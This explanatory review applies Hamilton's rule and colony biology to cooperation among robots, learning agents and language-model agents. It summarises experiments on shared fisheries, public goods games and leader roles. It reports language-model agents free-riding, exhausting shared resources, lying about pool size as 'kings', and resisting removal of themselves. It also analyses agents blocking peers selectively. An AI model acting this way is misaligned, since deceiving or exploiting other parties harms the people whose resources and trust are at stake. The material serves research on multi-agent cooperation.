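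Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by *c* and raises the other's by *b*, so it changes the cooperating agent's reward by *hb* − *c*. The reward rises if *c* < *hb*, which is Hamilton's rule with *h* in place of relatedness. An overlap of 3/4 does not remove every dilemma. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 1.2, cooperating would change the reward by 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so both agents would defect, and each would miss the payoff of 0.2 that mutual cooperation would have given it.

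*h* plays the same part in the formula as relatedness but differs from it by counting every match, including those that two strangers would have by chance. If each position has two equally common variants, strangers match at half of them on average, so an *h* of 3/4 corresponds to a relatedness of 1/2. A designer can use either number as a weight, but natural selection would favour less help than the formula gives with *h*.

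In their first experiment, Rosseau and colleagues used strings of six positions, with two possible variants at each position, and created one agent for each of the 64 possible strings. Every agent repeatedly played every other. Each agent could tell its opponents apart but could not see their strings or remember their past moves. For each opponent, it kept a table of the reward it expected from cooperating and from defecting.

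The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded the cost-to-benefit ratio, *c*/*b*, whether the population started out cooperating, defecting or mixed. At a ratio of 0.4, for example, an agent should cooperate with the 41 others that match it at three or more positions and defect against the other 22. Without the weighting, all the agents defected.

In the second experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart, so each had to treat them all alike. The agents formed eight communities of eight, and all members of a community had the same three-position string. Each agent had an average of nine neighbours. Agents cooperated more when fewer of their neighbours came from other communities and when the benefit was larger relative to the cost. They still cooperated somewhat without the weighting, but less.

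An agent with a single strategy should respond to its average similarity to its neighbours, much as a honey bee worker that cannot recognise full sisters should respond to the average relatedness in her colony. If links between communities are as likely as links within them, the average similarity is about 0.49, and cooperation is worthwhile when the benefit to the neighbour is more than about twice the agent's own loss. If links between communities are a tenth as likely as links within them, the average rises to about 0.75, and the benefit only has to be more than about 1.3 times the loss.

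These results show that simple learners can find the behaviour that the reward formula makes most rewarding. They are not independent evidence for Hamilton's rule, because the formula already implies it. The learners considered only the immediate reward, so they could not learn to cooperate now in order to receive help later.

### An agent with two friends who are enemies

When similarity is a matter of degree, agents can form overlapping alliances rather than separate teams. Suppose agent A has the string 11111, B has 11100 and C has 00111. A matches each of the others at three of the five positions (0.6), but B and C match only at the middle one (0.2). If an agent that cooperates loses half as much as its partner gains, A should cooperate with both B and C, while B and C should defect against each other. Honey bee families have a similar pattern, since a queen is more closely related to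 her daughters than daughters with different fathers are to each other.

The 64 agents in the first experiment presumably included trios like this, but they could oppose one another only by withholding help. As future work, Rosseau and colleagues propose a richer test in Neural MMO, a video game in which agents gather food and water and can attack one another. When resources are scarce, B and C might fight. A might then mediate, or it might join one against the other, because it would do better if one of them survived than if they destroyed each other.

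### How much overlap is enough

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied how much agents' interests must overlap for them to cooperate in games with many steps. They found this by experiment, because such games have no simple *b* and *c* from which to calculate it. Each of *n* agents keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level* is the largest *s* at which the agents still cooperate fully.

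Only the relative size of the weights affects an agent's choices, so we can convert *s* to objective overlap by dividing the weight on one other agent by the weight on oneself:

overlap = (1 − *s*) / ((*n* − 1)*s*)

In a two-player example from *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), cooperating is always the better choice if each player keeps less than three-quarters of its reward. This corresponds to an overlap of more than 1/3.

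Willis and colleagues trained neural networks in simulated worlds, including Commons Harvest, where agents pick apples from patches that regrow faster when more apples are left and never regrow once empty. Groups of two to four self-interested agents managed the patches well, but groups of five to seven picked them empty. The team took seven agents that had learned to overharvest and gradually made them share more of their rewards. The average harvest was 295 apples when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. The overlap needed was therefore between about 0.33 and 0.4.

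In a second world, Clean Up, apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. Here the overlap needed was between about 0.4 and 0.5. In one recorded run, an agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples, so its whole reward came from its share of the others' harvest.

These values are approximate because they come from five training runs and a limited set of sharing levels. They also depend on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had trained alone could learn to cooperate with slightly less sharing than agents that had learned to overharvest together.

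More overlap than necessary did not improve the results. When the team started with agents that had trained alone, the agents performed best in both worlds at the self-interest level, not when they valued everyone's reward equally. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily when its reward depends more on its own actions.

In a third environment, sharing rewards slightly reduced performance. Agents could eat mushrooms that benefited only themselves or mushrooms that benefited everyone, and eating either kind made it spread. Even a self-interested agent gained by eating the shared kind, because other agents would later eat the mushrooms that grew as a result. Agents often failed to learn this because the reward came so much later. Sharing rewards can resolve a conflict of interest, but these agents' interests already agreed and their difficulty was in learning.

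### Robots whose tasks differ in importance

Engineers have also applied Hamilton's rule to robots that have separate tasks but can get in each other's way. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace reproductive success with progress towards a goal, such as a place the robot has to reach. They replace relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own:

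*r<sub>ij</sub>* = *w<sub>j</sub>* / *w<sub>i</sub>*

Robot *i* may take an action that slows its own progress only if the benefit to the robots it affects, weighted by these ratios, at least equals its own loss.

Two robots with quite different tasks of equal importance have a "relatedness" of 1, so this ratio does not measure how much their tasks have in common. The ratio can also exceed 1, which neither relatedness nor objective overlap can. A robot whose task has an importance of 1 would give up as much as 1,000 units of its own progress for one unit of progress by a robot whose task has an importance of 1,000.

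In one simulation, two robots had to swap places but moved apart whenever they came close, so they would normally have blocked each other. When they followed the altruistic rule and their tasks were equally important, they got past each other. When one robot's task was less important, that robot backed up and took the longer way round. In another simulation, with eight robots, one task had an importance of 1,000,000, another had 1,000 and the rest had 1. The other robots changed course to avoid the one with the most important task. Butler and Egerstedt also proved that if every robot follows the rule, and whenever one robot affects another the other affects it too, any movement away from one goal is offset by progress towards others, with each goal weighted by its importance.

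These weights remove a conflict that remains between relatives that are not clones. Suppose that robot *i* can give up *c* units of progress to gain *b* units for robot *j*. Robot *i* should do so by its own weighting if *b* × *w<sub>j</sub>*/*w<sub>i</sub>* > *c*, and by *j*'s weighting if *b* > *c* × *w<sub>i</sub>*/*w<sub>j</sub>*, which is the same condition. The robots' interests never conflict, because each is in effect maximising the same total, everyone's progress weighted by importance. In this respect they are more like the cells of a body than the members of a colony, who can disagree over a range of costs, as the calculation for two ant lineages showed.

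### Weights that depend on danger

*Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule from progress to safety. Each agent has a safety margin, which measures how far it is from breaking a limit, such as the edge of an area it must not leave. The agent's safety is weighted by a fixed number, set by the designer, divided by this margin. If two agents have the same fixed number but one has a fifth of the other's margin, that agent's safety counts five times as much. The weights therefore change as the agents move, and an agent far from its limit gives up some of its margin to help one that is close to its own.

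The team proved that when one agent's safety is far more important than its neighbours', the altruistic rule never narrows that agent's range of safe actions and may widen it. They illustrated this with two simulated agents on a line. Each had to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, but a rule for keeping formation pushed them towards a separation of 1.4, which would have taken at least one of them over its limit. With fixed numbers of 1 and 1,000, the favoured agent had a wider choice of safe actions. Both agents stayed within their limits, but they had also done so without altruism, so the simulation doesn't show that altruism prevented an accident.

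*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) describes four robots exploring a map with two known hazards. The weights are again ratios, here of the robots' values, so a lower-value robot gives more weight to a higher-value robot's losses. In one example, two robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15, and the lower-value pair did more of the exploring near the hazards. Over 50 trials in each of five configurations, altruistic robots mapped about as much as selfish ones and generally kept further apart, which reduced duplicated work. In some configurations, they also put less value at risk. The team has run the planner on real wheeled robots.

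The same paper proves that robots with these weights share a single objective, but this does not guarantee that they find the best plan. The robots update their routes one at a time, so they can settle on a set of routes that no robot can improve alone, although several could improve it by changing together. The proof that the robots reach the best plan excludes this case by assuming that the shared objective has only one peak.

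Engineers have also applied Hamilton's rule to whole teams. In *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (2025), one team gives robots to another only if the exchange benefits the teams as a whole. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) uses the rule to decide which transfers are acceptable and a learned policy to choose among them.

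### Agents that cannot change their own weights

In all these experiments with weighted rewards, the designer decided how much one agent's success counted for another. Even in the safety system, where the weights vary, the agents have no control over the formula. If they did, one agent could gain at the other's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if one agent set its *h* to 0 while the other kept 3/4, the first would defect and the second would continue to cooperate. The first agent's own payoff would rise from 2 to 3, and the other's would fall from 2 to −1.

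Measured by its present reward, the first agent would drop from 3.5 to 2.25 if it made this change, so an agent that looked ahead using that reward would keep its weight unchanged. But a training process that kept the agents with the highest payoffs of their own would favour the agent with no stake in the other's payoff.

The evolved robots had some protection against this. Where relatedness was high, a genome that stopped sharing would soon be in groups full of its own copies, which did not share either. The learning agents had no such protection. Those playing the prisoner's dilemma also could not punish a defector, although language-model agents can in some other experiments.

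Other researchers have given agents some control over their stakes in each other's rewards. Willis and colleagues describe one system in which agents trade shares in one another's rewards, and others in which agents can give rewards away. Willis and colleagues instead chose a fixed share, agreed in advance, because agents that decide on each transfer separately also have to learn when to make one.

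## Language-model agents sharing a common resource

Unlike the agents in the experiments with weighted rewards, a language-model agent usually has no number in its reward that fixes how much another agent's success counts. Its choices depend on a written description of the task and payoffs, and on its earlier training. Researchers therefore have to infer its objective overlap from what it does when taking more for itself leaves less for the group.

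### Fishing from the same lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of this kind. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the stock never recovers if it falls below 5 tons. Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, made it last the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, averaged over the lake and two similar scenarios.

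These collapses are weak evidence of selfishness, because they hurt every agent. Five agents that empty the lake in the first month get an average of 20 tons each, but if each caught 10 tons a month, each would get 120 tons in a year. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Agents did better when the prompt described what would happen if everyone took too much.

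GovSim agents can restrain each other only by talking, which reduced overuse by 21%. In one test, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer started with large catches and reduced them after discussions with the group. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) mixed two models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, and found that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave more like it.

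Newer models still fail often, although the later tests use different rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two versions of Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3. Each of the five agents in a run needed seven fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. When the lake could easily feed all five, at least one agent lasted 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, but all five avoided starvation in only 52.5%.

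### Choosing a group that allows sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents punish and reward each other. They adapted a *public goods game* that other researchers had run with people. Seven agents, again all running on the same model, play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joins either a group that allows these sanctions or one that doesn't. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's project. The experimenters multiply each group's contributions by 1.6 and divide the result equally among its members.

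If all seven agents are in one group, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to every member, so the contributor loses 0.77 and the other six gain 1.37 in total. An agent does best by contributing nothing if it has no stake in the others, and by contributing everything if its objective overlap with them is above about 0.56.

Each agent also has 20 tokens for a second stage. In the group with sanctions, it can spend one token to raise another member's payoff by one or to lower it by three. If nobody uses punishment, each agent earns 52 tokens a round when everyone contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes. Agents cannot talk, and their labels change every round, so none can build a reputation.

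| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
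| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |
| People, in the earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Not reported |

*One run only; the other models had five.

The o1 and o3-mini models are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They all contributed less than the four conventional models. One o1-mini agent justified contributing nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff.

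It is less clear that the reasoning itself caused the free-riding, because the two kinds of model also differ in other ways. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as the amount of reasoning increased, although free-riding was also most common at the highest setting. In Rehm's fishery, extended reasoning helped the group when fish were scarce. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so later reasoning models may behave differently.

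The o1-mini agents did not seem to give the others' gains a fixed weight either. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, the overlap needed for full contribution fell from 0.56 to 0.3. Agents with a fixed overlap should have contributed at least as much as before, but o1-mini's average fell to 1.4 tokens. The researchers did only one run at the higher multiplier.

### Punishment compared with worker policing

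When a honey bee worker eats another worker's egg, she loses little, the worker that laid it loses a son, and most of the colony's workers gain. Similarly, in the public goods game, a punisher gives up one token and the target loses three.

Punishment could also make free-riding unprofitable. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to punish it. Many enforcers can share the work of stopping one cheat, as in a large bee colony.

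It is less certain that the group benefits. Eating a worker's egg undoes the cheating and frees the cell, but punishing a free-rider leaves its contribution unchanged and destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The group gains only if contributions rise later, and the punisher recovers its token only if the others contribute about 4.4 more tokens as a result. In this respect, the punishment is more like attacking a laying worker than eating her egg.

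The agents rarely relied on punishment. Every model used more rewards than punishments, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, so it leaves the group's total unchanged. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation does not seem to have depended on the threat of punishment, since its agents still contributed 18.8 tokens on average in a single run where a punishment removed one token instead of three.

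The agents running on o3-mini at high effort punished the most relative to rewarding. In their run, each earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed anything. Given their contributions, each should have earned about 47.5 without punishment. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game, so it must have taken about 10.5 tokens from each agent per round, more than the agents gained through contributions.

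These results do not isolate the effect of having sanctions available, because the agents chose their own groups. Models that more often chose the group with sanctions generally earned more, but they may have been more cooperative anyway.

### Voting to remove a member

Rehm gave the fishing agents a different way to enforce rules. They could propose laws written as short computer programs, for example to limit catches, fine agents, share savings or remove a member. If a majority voted for a law, its program ran every round, so no agent had to pay to enforce it. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

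In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. The agents could save the group by removing one member early. They never avoided starvation for 12 rounds without laws, and did so in only 2.5% of runs with laws. They often proposed removing someone, but across all versions of the fishery they passed only 1.6% of the laws whose preview named a victim.

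Rehm then showed agents the same removal law in different forms. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to support their own law if it turned out to remove them instead of another agent. For Qwen 3.5 122B, support fell from 85% to 3%.

| Action | Does the enforcer pay? | What does the target lose? | Does the group gain? |
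|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee worker eats another worker's egg | Probably a little time | A son | Most workers do |
| GovSim agents talk to a greedy newcomer | Almost nothing | Nothing directly | Yes, if it reduces its catch |
| Agent punishes in the public goods game | One token | Three tokens | Only if later contributions rise enough |
| Agents vote to remove a member | Nothing after the vote | Its place in the group | Yes, if the rest can then live on the yield |

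The removal laws are less like policing than they appear in the last column, because the target may not have taken more than its share. An agent can be removed simply because the group has one member too many. An executed raider ant's genes are still passed on by her genetically identical nestmates, but a removed agent gains from the others' survival only if its objective gives their survival some weight.

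Extended reasoning and a shared reserve each raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. With extended reasoning, the agents removed members in all 11 successful runs. With the reserve, which held 100 units that the agents could distribute by law, all five members survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs. The reserve made it possible to feed everyone, so the agents rarely had to decide whom to remove.

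### A boss or a king

The agents in these games had equal powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies games in which one agent has an advantage. Borah tested 11 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-4.1, Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. In each game, four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each agent can normally take up to $30 a round, in steps of $3. The remaining money then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains.

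An agent earns one point for each $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. If it takes another $3, it gains 1 point but all four agents lose 0.75 points each, so it ends up 0.25 points ahead while the other three lose 2.25 points in total. If the pool will refill completely anyway, an overlap of more than 1/9 makes restraint worthwhile.

Borah compared four conditions. In the first, all four agents choose at once. In the second, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the other three took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king first tells the others the size of the pool, and may lie. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for the six models Borah examined most closely.

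| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 11 models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. Each figure in the table comes from only five runs, but the overall decline is large. The pool also collapsed sooner in models whose leaders took a larger share of what remained (correlation −0.86).

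A king that empties the pool early also harms itself. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes all of it earns 25 points once. If it takes only $15, it earns 20 points, the pool refills, and it can do the same next round. Even a completely selfish king should therefore preserve the pool until the last round. In the successful runs that Borah illustrates, the GPT-4o and o3 kings roughly did this, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

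When Borah posed this problem separately, as a choice between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds, the six models in the table answered correctly 92–96% of the time. Several of them still exhausted the pool in the game. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a similar case with a renewable energy reserve. In its standard version, users that each considered only their own returns would preserve the reserve, so agents that drain it are acting against their own interests.

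The collapses under a king therefore show the danger of letting one agent determine the outcome when no other agent can correct it, but they are not clear evidence that the king's interests conflicted with the group's. The subordinates could not talk, and they could not punish or remove the king, so the experiment contains nothing like policing. Bumblebee workers, by contrast, can kill a queen that eats their eggs.

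### Telling a model that it is playing against itself

In GovSim, *Corrupted by Reasoning* and Borah's main experiments, the agents in each group were copies of one model. o1-mini agents still free-rode on each other, but their prompts did not include the fact that they were copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether telling models this changes how much they contribute.

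The study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. In each of 20 rounds, two agents each received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so each point contributed lowered the contributor's payoff by 0.2 points and raised the other agent's by 0.8. Some prompts told the agent that its opponent was the same model, while others called it only "another AI agent". The prompts also varied the goal: some told agents to prioritise collective welfare, some told them to prioritise their own payoff, and some gave no goal.

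In the first two studies, the claim that an agent was facing itself was false, since GPT-4o played Sonnet 4 and Llama played Qwen3. The table gives the change in average contribution when a prompt made this claim. The second study reworded the prompts and no longer reminded agents of their opponent each round or asked for their reasoning.

| Model | Both told to be collective: first study | Second study | Both told to be selfish: first study | Second study |
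|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models told they were playing themselves contributed less when both prompts were collective and more when both were selfish. Long and Teplica think the effect persisted more weakly in the second study, but most of the differences became very small and some changed direction. The wording and procedure therefore seem to matter at least as much as the opponent's supposed identity.

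The third study used four real copies of each model. Sonnet 4 agents with a collective prompt contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when told they were playing against copies. Qwen3 agents with a selfish prompt also contributed more, whereas Llama agents with the same prompt contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were significant.

These results do not show a general preference for copies. The experiment lacked a condition that named a different model as the opponent, so some of the effect may come from naming any model at all. It had no punishment stage, so it did not test whether models enforce cooperation differently among copies.

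Two agents can run identical models and still have no overlap in their objectives. A clonal ant's genes spread when her sisters reproduce, but an agent instructed to maximise its own points gains nothing when its copy scores.

Copies could still have another reason to cooperate. If two copies with the same prompt always make the same choice, each gets 16 points a round when both contribute everything and 10 when neither contributes. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does should contribute, even if it gives no weight to the other's score. Long and Teplica's agents sometimes mentioned that their opponent had similar reasoning abilities, but seldom discussed what it meant to play against themselves.

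### Interests assigned by the prompt

An insect's interests follow from its relatedness to the rest of the colony, but a language-model agent's apparent interests can change with a single sentence. The prompts in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) include the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your final payout," so an agent that takes more than its share may simply be following instructions. In Rehm's fishery, agents' support for a law removing themselves ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on one sentence of framing.

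This problem remains even without an explicit goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents none, but the prompts displayed each agent's earnings and asked for the best strategy. When the researchers presented the same game as a community project, free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%. Free-riding was still common, so the original wording does not fully explain it.

Models' training data may also include descriptions of these games. Economists have published many accounts of public goods games, usually with the standard prediction that a selfish player contributes nothing. A model may contribute nothing because it is repeating that prediction, or contribute generously because it is imitating descriptions of cooperative people.

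*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes and found some evidence that the models respond to the type of game instead of working out each situation. People's contributions usually decline over repeated rounds, but the models' stayed level or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but did not contribute less when the prompt identified the last round. Other models do respond to the last round, as Borah's kings did, so this result may not apply to language models in general.

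Success in these games also did not affect which agents took part in the next one. A free-rider that earned more than its partners was not copied more often, and the researchers did not train the models on the results. Honey bee policing, by contrast, has lasted even though selection favours workers whose eggs escape it. None of the language-model experiments tested whether sanctions would keep working against agents that selection or further training had made better at evading them.

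## Colonies compared with bodies as models for groups of AI agents

An insect colony resembles a body in many ways. *Human societal development*, a paper on whether human societies are becoming individuals, describes ants and bees as the mobile equivalents of an organism's cells. But in most colonies a worker can benefit by harming her nestmates, while a healthy cell gains nothing by harming the body. A group of AI agents could be like either, depending on how people set it up.

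| | Body | Insect colony | Agent collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Nearly all their genes | Some of their genes, a nest and a food supply | Sometimes a model, a task or a supply of computer time |
| What a member can gain privately | Nothing, unless it mutates | Sons, or a place as queen | A higher score, if its task has a score of its own |
| Who reproduces | Egg and sperm cells | The queen, and sometimes workers | Usually nobody: people copy, retrain and replace agents |
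| Who enforces cooperation | Immune cells, among others | Workers, and queens in small colonies | Developers, and other agents if they have the means |
| What happens to defectors | The immune system destroys some, and others form tumours | Nestmates eat their eggs, attack them or kill them | People stop or retrain them, if they notice |
| Whether groups compete | Yes, through survival and reproduction | Yes, through survival and reproduction | Only if people keep or copy the more successful groups |

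### Ant colonies as models of cooperation

Some writers recommend ant colonies as a model for AI because ants cooperate well. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how the carpenter ant *Camponotus sanctus* chooses a new nest. Each scout assesses the sites for itself, and the majority sometimes gives up its favourite site to keep the colony together. Individual ants may choose wrongly 43% of the time, but the colony can be right up to 95% of the time. The article suggests that groups of AI agents could similarly correct one another's errors and biases.

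The ants' interests largely agree when they choose a nest, since they all lose if the nest is bad. The article does not discuss the conflicts over reproduction that divide many colonies. It acknowledges that evolution shaped the ants' collective decisions for survival rather than ethics.

Pooling judgments also works best when members make different mistakes. If each ant independently picked the better of two sites 57% of the time, a majority vote among about 135 ants would be right 95% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 57% of the time, however many ants took part. Copies of one AI model probably share many of their mistakes, so they may gain less from a vote than a mixed group would.

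Another comparison is between an ant colony and a fully automated firm made up of many AI agents. An economist might describe either one as a market, a biologist as an organism, and a cognitive scientist as a system that processes information. The firm could seem safe under one description and dangerous under another. For example, it might obey every market rule while its rivalry with other firms created risks that none of them had a reason to reduce. This comparison is about how to describe the whole group, so it is little help in working out what one member could gain by undermining another.

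Little published work tests the colony comparison directly. The experiments with robots, learning agents and language models tested parts of it, such as Hamilton's rule and the effects of punishment. None of them was designed to test whether a colony or a body better predicts how a group of agents behaves.

### Shared weights and shared objectives

A language model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds to any input. Two agents that run on the same weights resemble clones, but differences in their prompts, users or memories of earlier work can give them different objectives, and so can scoring their tasks separately.

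When one copy of a model negotiates a price for a buyer and another negotiates for the seller, every dollar that one gains for its user is a dollar the other's user loses, even though the copies have identical weights. Two agents that run on quite different models, by contrast, could have the same objective if both aimed only for a high team score.

Selection ties an insect's interests to its relatedness to other insects, but nothing similar ties an agent's objective to its weights. For agents, shared objectives are therefore a closer counterpart of relatedness than shared weights, and objective overlap takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule, as it did in Rosseau and colleagues' reward formula.

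Using the same weights does not align agents' interests during training either, because what the model learns depends on how the developer assigns credit. For example, an action might raise one copy's score by 1 and lower another copy's score by 2. If training credits the action only with the score of the copy that took it, the shared model will learn to take it more often. If training credits the action with both scores, the total is −1, and the model will learn to avoid it.

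Shared weights can still lead to cooperation if copies tend to make the same choices. The language-model experiments raised this possibility for copies that always choose alike, but a weaker tendency can be enough. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma expects its copy to match its choice with probability *q*. If it cooperates, it pays *c* and can expect to receive *qb*. If it defects, it can expect (1 − *q*)*b*. Cooperating gives the better expected result if

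(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule with 2*q* − 1 in place of relatedness. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, the agent should cooperate when *q* is above 2/3, even if it gives no weight to its copy's payoff.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents could cause harm, notes that agents may often meet others very similar to themselves. It associates reasoning from this similarity with *evidential decision theory*, under which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Many decision theorists reject that approach because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. The similarity also gives agents less reason to cooperate if their prompts make them choose differently. If *q*, the probability that a copy makes the same choice, falls to 1/2, an agent's own choice no longer helps predict its copy's, and this reason to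 cooperate disappears. In Long and Teplica's experiments, telling models that they were playing against themselves had no consistent effect.

### When an agent gains by blocking a peer

We can adapt the calculation for honey bee policing to agents. The version here is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Suppose nine agents share a limited supply of computer time. Each has a private task with its own score, and together they maintain one program. If one agent starts to spend shared time on its private task, another can block it, which frees the time for the shared program.

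Let *G* be the blocking agent's overlap with the collective's result and *P* its mean overlap with its peers' private results. It gives its own private result a weight of 1. If blocking takes *x* units from a peer's private result and adds *y* units to the collective's result, the value to the blocking agent changes by

*Gy* − *Px*

If the collective gains one unit for every unit the peer loses, *x* equals *y*, and the agent benefits from blocking whenever *G* is greater than *P*.

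Suppose two of the agent's eight peers work for the same user, and its overlap with each is 0.6. The other six work for other users, and its overlap with each is 0.1. *P* is then (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.1)/8, or 0.225.

| Case | *G* | *P* | Change in value when 10 units move to the collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a larger stake in the collective | 0.3 | 0.225 | +0.75 |
| Agent at the threshold | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
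| Agent with a smaller stake in the collective | 0.2 | 0.225 | −0.25 |
| Agent with six peers, not two, working for its own user | 0.3 | 0.475 | −1.75 |
| Honey bee worker whose queen mated with ten males (10 eggs) | 0.25 | 0.15 | +1.0 |

The agent in the first row gains by blocking its peers, but it would also gain by taking the computer time for itself, because ten units of its own result are worth 10 to it and ten units of the collective's result are worth only 3. In the same way, a honey bee worker benefits both from laying eggs and from eating other workers' eggs.

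The collective's gain need not equal the peer's loss. In the first row, where the peer loses 10 units, the agent benefits from blocking it if the collective gains more than 7.5. If the peer has the same overlap with the collective as the agent does, it benefits from being blocked only if the collective gains more than about 33 units. Between these values, the two agents' interests conflict. If every agent had an overlap of 1 with everything, both thresholds would be 10 units, and the agents would always agree about whether to block one of them. Blocking would then prevent waste or correct an error, as the executions seem to do among clonal raider ants.

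This calculation uses several assumptions from the honey bee case. One is that the blocking agent cannot tell which peer it has caught, so only its mean overlap with its peers matters. This seems to hold for honey bees, but an AI agent can often see a peer's name or instructions. In the first row, an agent with this information would gain 2 by blocking a peer that works for another user and lose 3 by blocking one that works for its own user. It might therefore enforce the rules only against other users' agents.

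Another assumption is that the blocked resource goes to the collective, as when a queen bee refills an emptied cell, and that the enforcer loses nothing. Among AI agents, however, blocked computer time might go unused, and the agent that blocks it might use up some of its own budget or face retaliation.

The calculation also assumes that agents do what serves their objectives. In bees, selection has had many generations to fit behaviour to the relatedness values. Language-model agents may not act consistently on their objectives, and in several experiments they used up resources that they would have benefited from preserving.

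If the assumptions roughly hold, raising *G* would make agents less inclined to take shared resources and more inclined to stop others from taking them. Raising only *P* would make them more tolerant of each other's private gains, like full sisters that would benefit from leaving each other's eggs alone. Rewarding agents for one another's scores, which also seems to encourage cooperation, could therefore make them less willing to keep each other in check.

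### Whether designers can simply set the objectives

A bee cannot change how closely it is related to the rest of its colony, but designers can choose what their agents aim for. They could avoid these conflicts by giving every agent the same objective, as Butler and Egerstedt in effect did with their robots.

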